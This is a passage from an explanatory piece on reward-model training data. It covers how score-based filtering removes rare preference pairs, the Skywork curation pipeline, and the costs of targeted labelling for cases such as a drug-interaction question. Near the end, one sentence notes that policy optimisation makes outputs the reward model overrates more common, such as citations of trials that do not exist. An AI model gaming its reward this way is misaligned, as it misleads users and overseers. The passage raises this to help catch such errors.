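| Flip rate after dropping pairs | 0.6% | 31% |
| Flip rate if it flipped the labels instead | 5% | 80% |

Filtering makes the common labels much cleaner, but it removes three-quarters of the rare pairs and triples the share of wrong labels among the rest. If the dataset began with 100 rare pairs, their effective sample size would fall from 64 to about 4. Flipping the labels on the pairs that filtering removes would be worse, because every label would then match the reward model's prediction. Both methods would lower the overall share of wrong labels, so either would appear to have worked.

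Filtering by score can also change which prompts remain. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that in most of the datasets it examined, both chosen and rejected responses tended to score higher on more difficult prompts. Keeping only pairs with a high-scoring chosen response would therefore remove a larger share of easy prompts than difficult ones, even if the easy prompts were labelled correctly.

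The Skywork pipeline reduces the risk by combining several judges, including a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. When Liu and colleagues asked people to check a random sample of the filter's decisions, the people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept. But a random sample would contain few pairs of any one rare kind, so agreement could be this high even if the filter made errors like those in the table.

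On RewardBench 2, the largest Skywork model scored 66.2% on following precise instructions and 96.7% on safety, up from 42.5% and 93.3% for its predecessor of the same size. Curation did not prevent improvement in these broad categories, but neither score separately measures performance on cases as rare as the ibuprofen question.

Some of the loss is deliberate, because the Skywork annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They add that not all the discarded pairs are wrong or useless, and they leave it to future research to examine which pairs the pipeline removes and why.

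Lin and colleagues prevented one kind of imbalance by keeping the original proportion of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs when they filtered. A project could do the same for finer categories by dropping the same share of each instead of applying one threshold to the whole dataset. This would preserve the proportion of rare pairs, but in the table's example the filter would still tend to drop the wrong ones.

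People would need to check what the filter removes. If the dataset in the example had a million pairs, 100 of them rare, the filter would drop about 140,000 pairs, including about 74 of the rare ones. Checking every dropped pair at $0.70 each would cost about $98,000, while checking only the rare ones would cost about $52. A program that sorts dropped pairs by topic could therefore save most of the expense, if it recognises the rare kind.

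### Paying for rare cases directly

Targeted collection means choosing in advance which kinds of pairs to find and label. To get nine labels on a one-in-10,000 case by random sampling, a project would need to label about 90,000 pairs, which would cost $45,000 at $0.50 per label. Checking 90,000 prompts automatically at $0.001 each and labelling only the nine matches would cost less than $95.

The comparison slightly favours the automatic search, because the 90,000 random labels would also teach the reward model about everything else. But the same search can look for many kinds of rare case at once. For 1,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, it would find about 9,000 pairs, and labelling them would bring the total cost to about $4,600. The saving depends on the search finding most of the relevant prompts and on the developers knowing which kinds to look for.

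The Skywork project looked for gaps by examining its reward model's mistakes. In each round, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on the gold pairs and then retrieved similar pairs from the unverified data for AI models to label. If p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct label, the number of pairs retrieved is

- 8, if p is 0.5 or less;
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5.

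The system therefore adds eight similar pairs after a mistake, three after a correct answer with 70% confidence, and one after a correct answer with 95% confidence. It finds similar pairs by comparing both the conversations and AI-written descriptions of what each task requires.

Suppose the gold set contains ten pairs about drug interactions, and the reward model gets all of them wrong. The system could retrieve up to 80 more, if the unverified data contains that many and the system identifies them as similar. If one pair in 10,000 is about drug interactions, finding 80 by random sampling would take about 800,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect of this selection step separately from the rest of the pipeline.

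This search can begin only if the gold set already contains an example of the problem, and it cannot retrieve pairs that are missing from the source data. Over 95% of the Skywork pairs are in English and roughly 2.5% in Chinese, leaving less than 2.5% for all other languages. For a language that hardly appears in public datasets, a project would have to pay people to write prompts and compare responses.

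A developer could also search the current policy's output for unfamiliar patterns, such as citations of trials that do not exist, and send examples to annotators. This output is worth searching because optimisation makes responses that the reward model overrates more common in it.

A project that has found a few responses of a rare kind may be able to use them in more comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that the two responses in a pair need not answer the same prompt, and their theoretical analysis favours mixing prompts. For example, an accurate answer about ibuprofen could be paired with a false answer about another drug. Annotators would have to judge how well each response answered its own prompt, which may be harder than choosing between two answers to one question.

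Targeted pairs still need annotators who can recognise the right answer. For the ibuprofen question, that means paying a pharmacist instead of paying for more labels from people who make the same mistake.

The project should also hold out some of the targeted pairs as a test set. About 100 pairs with reliable labels would measure accuracy on the rare kind to within 10 percentage points.
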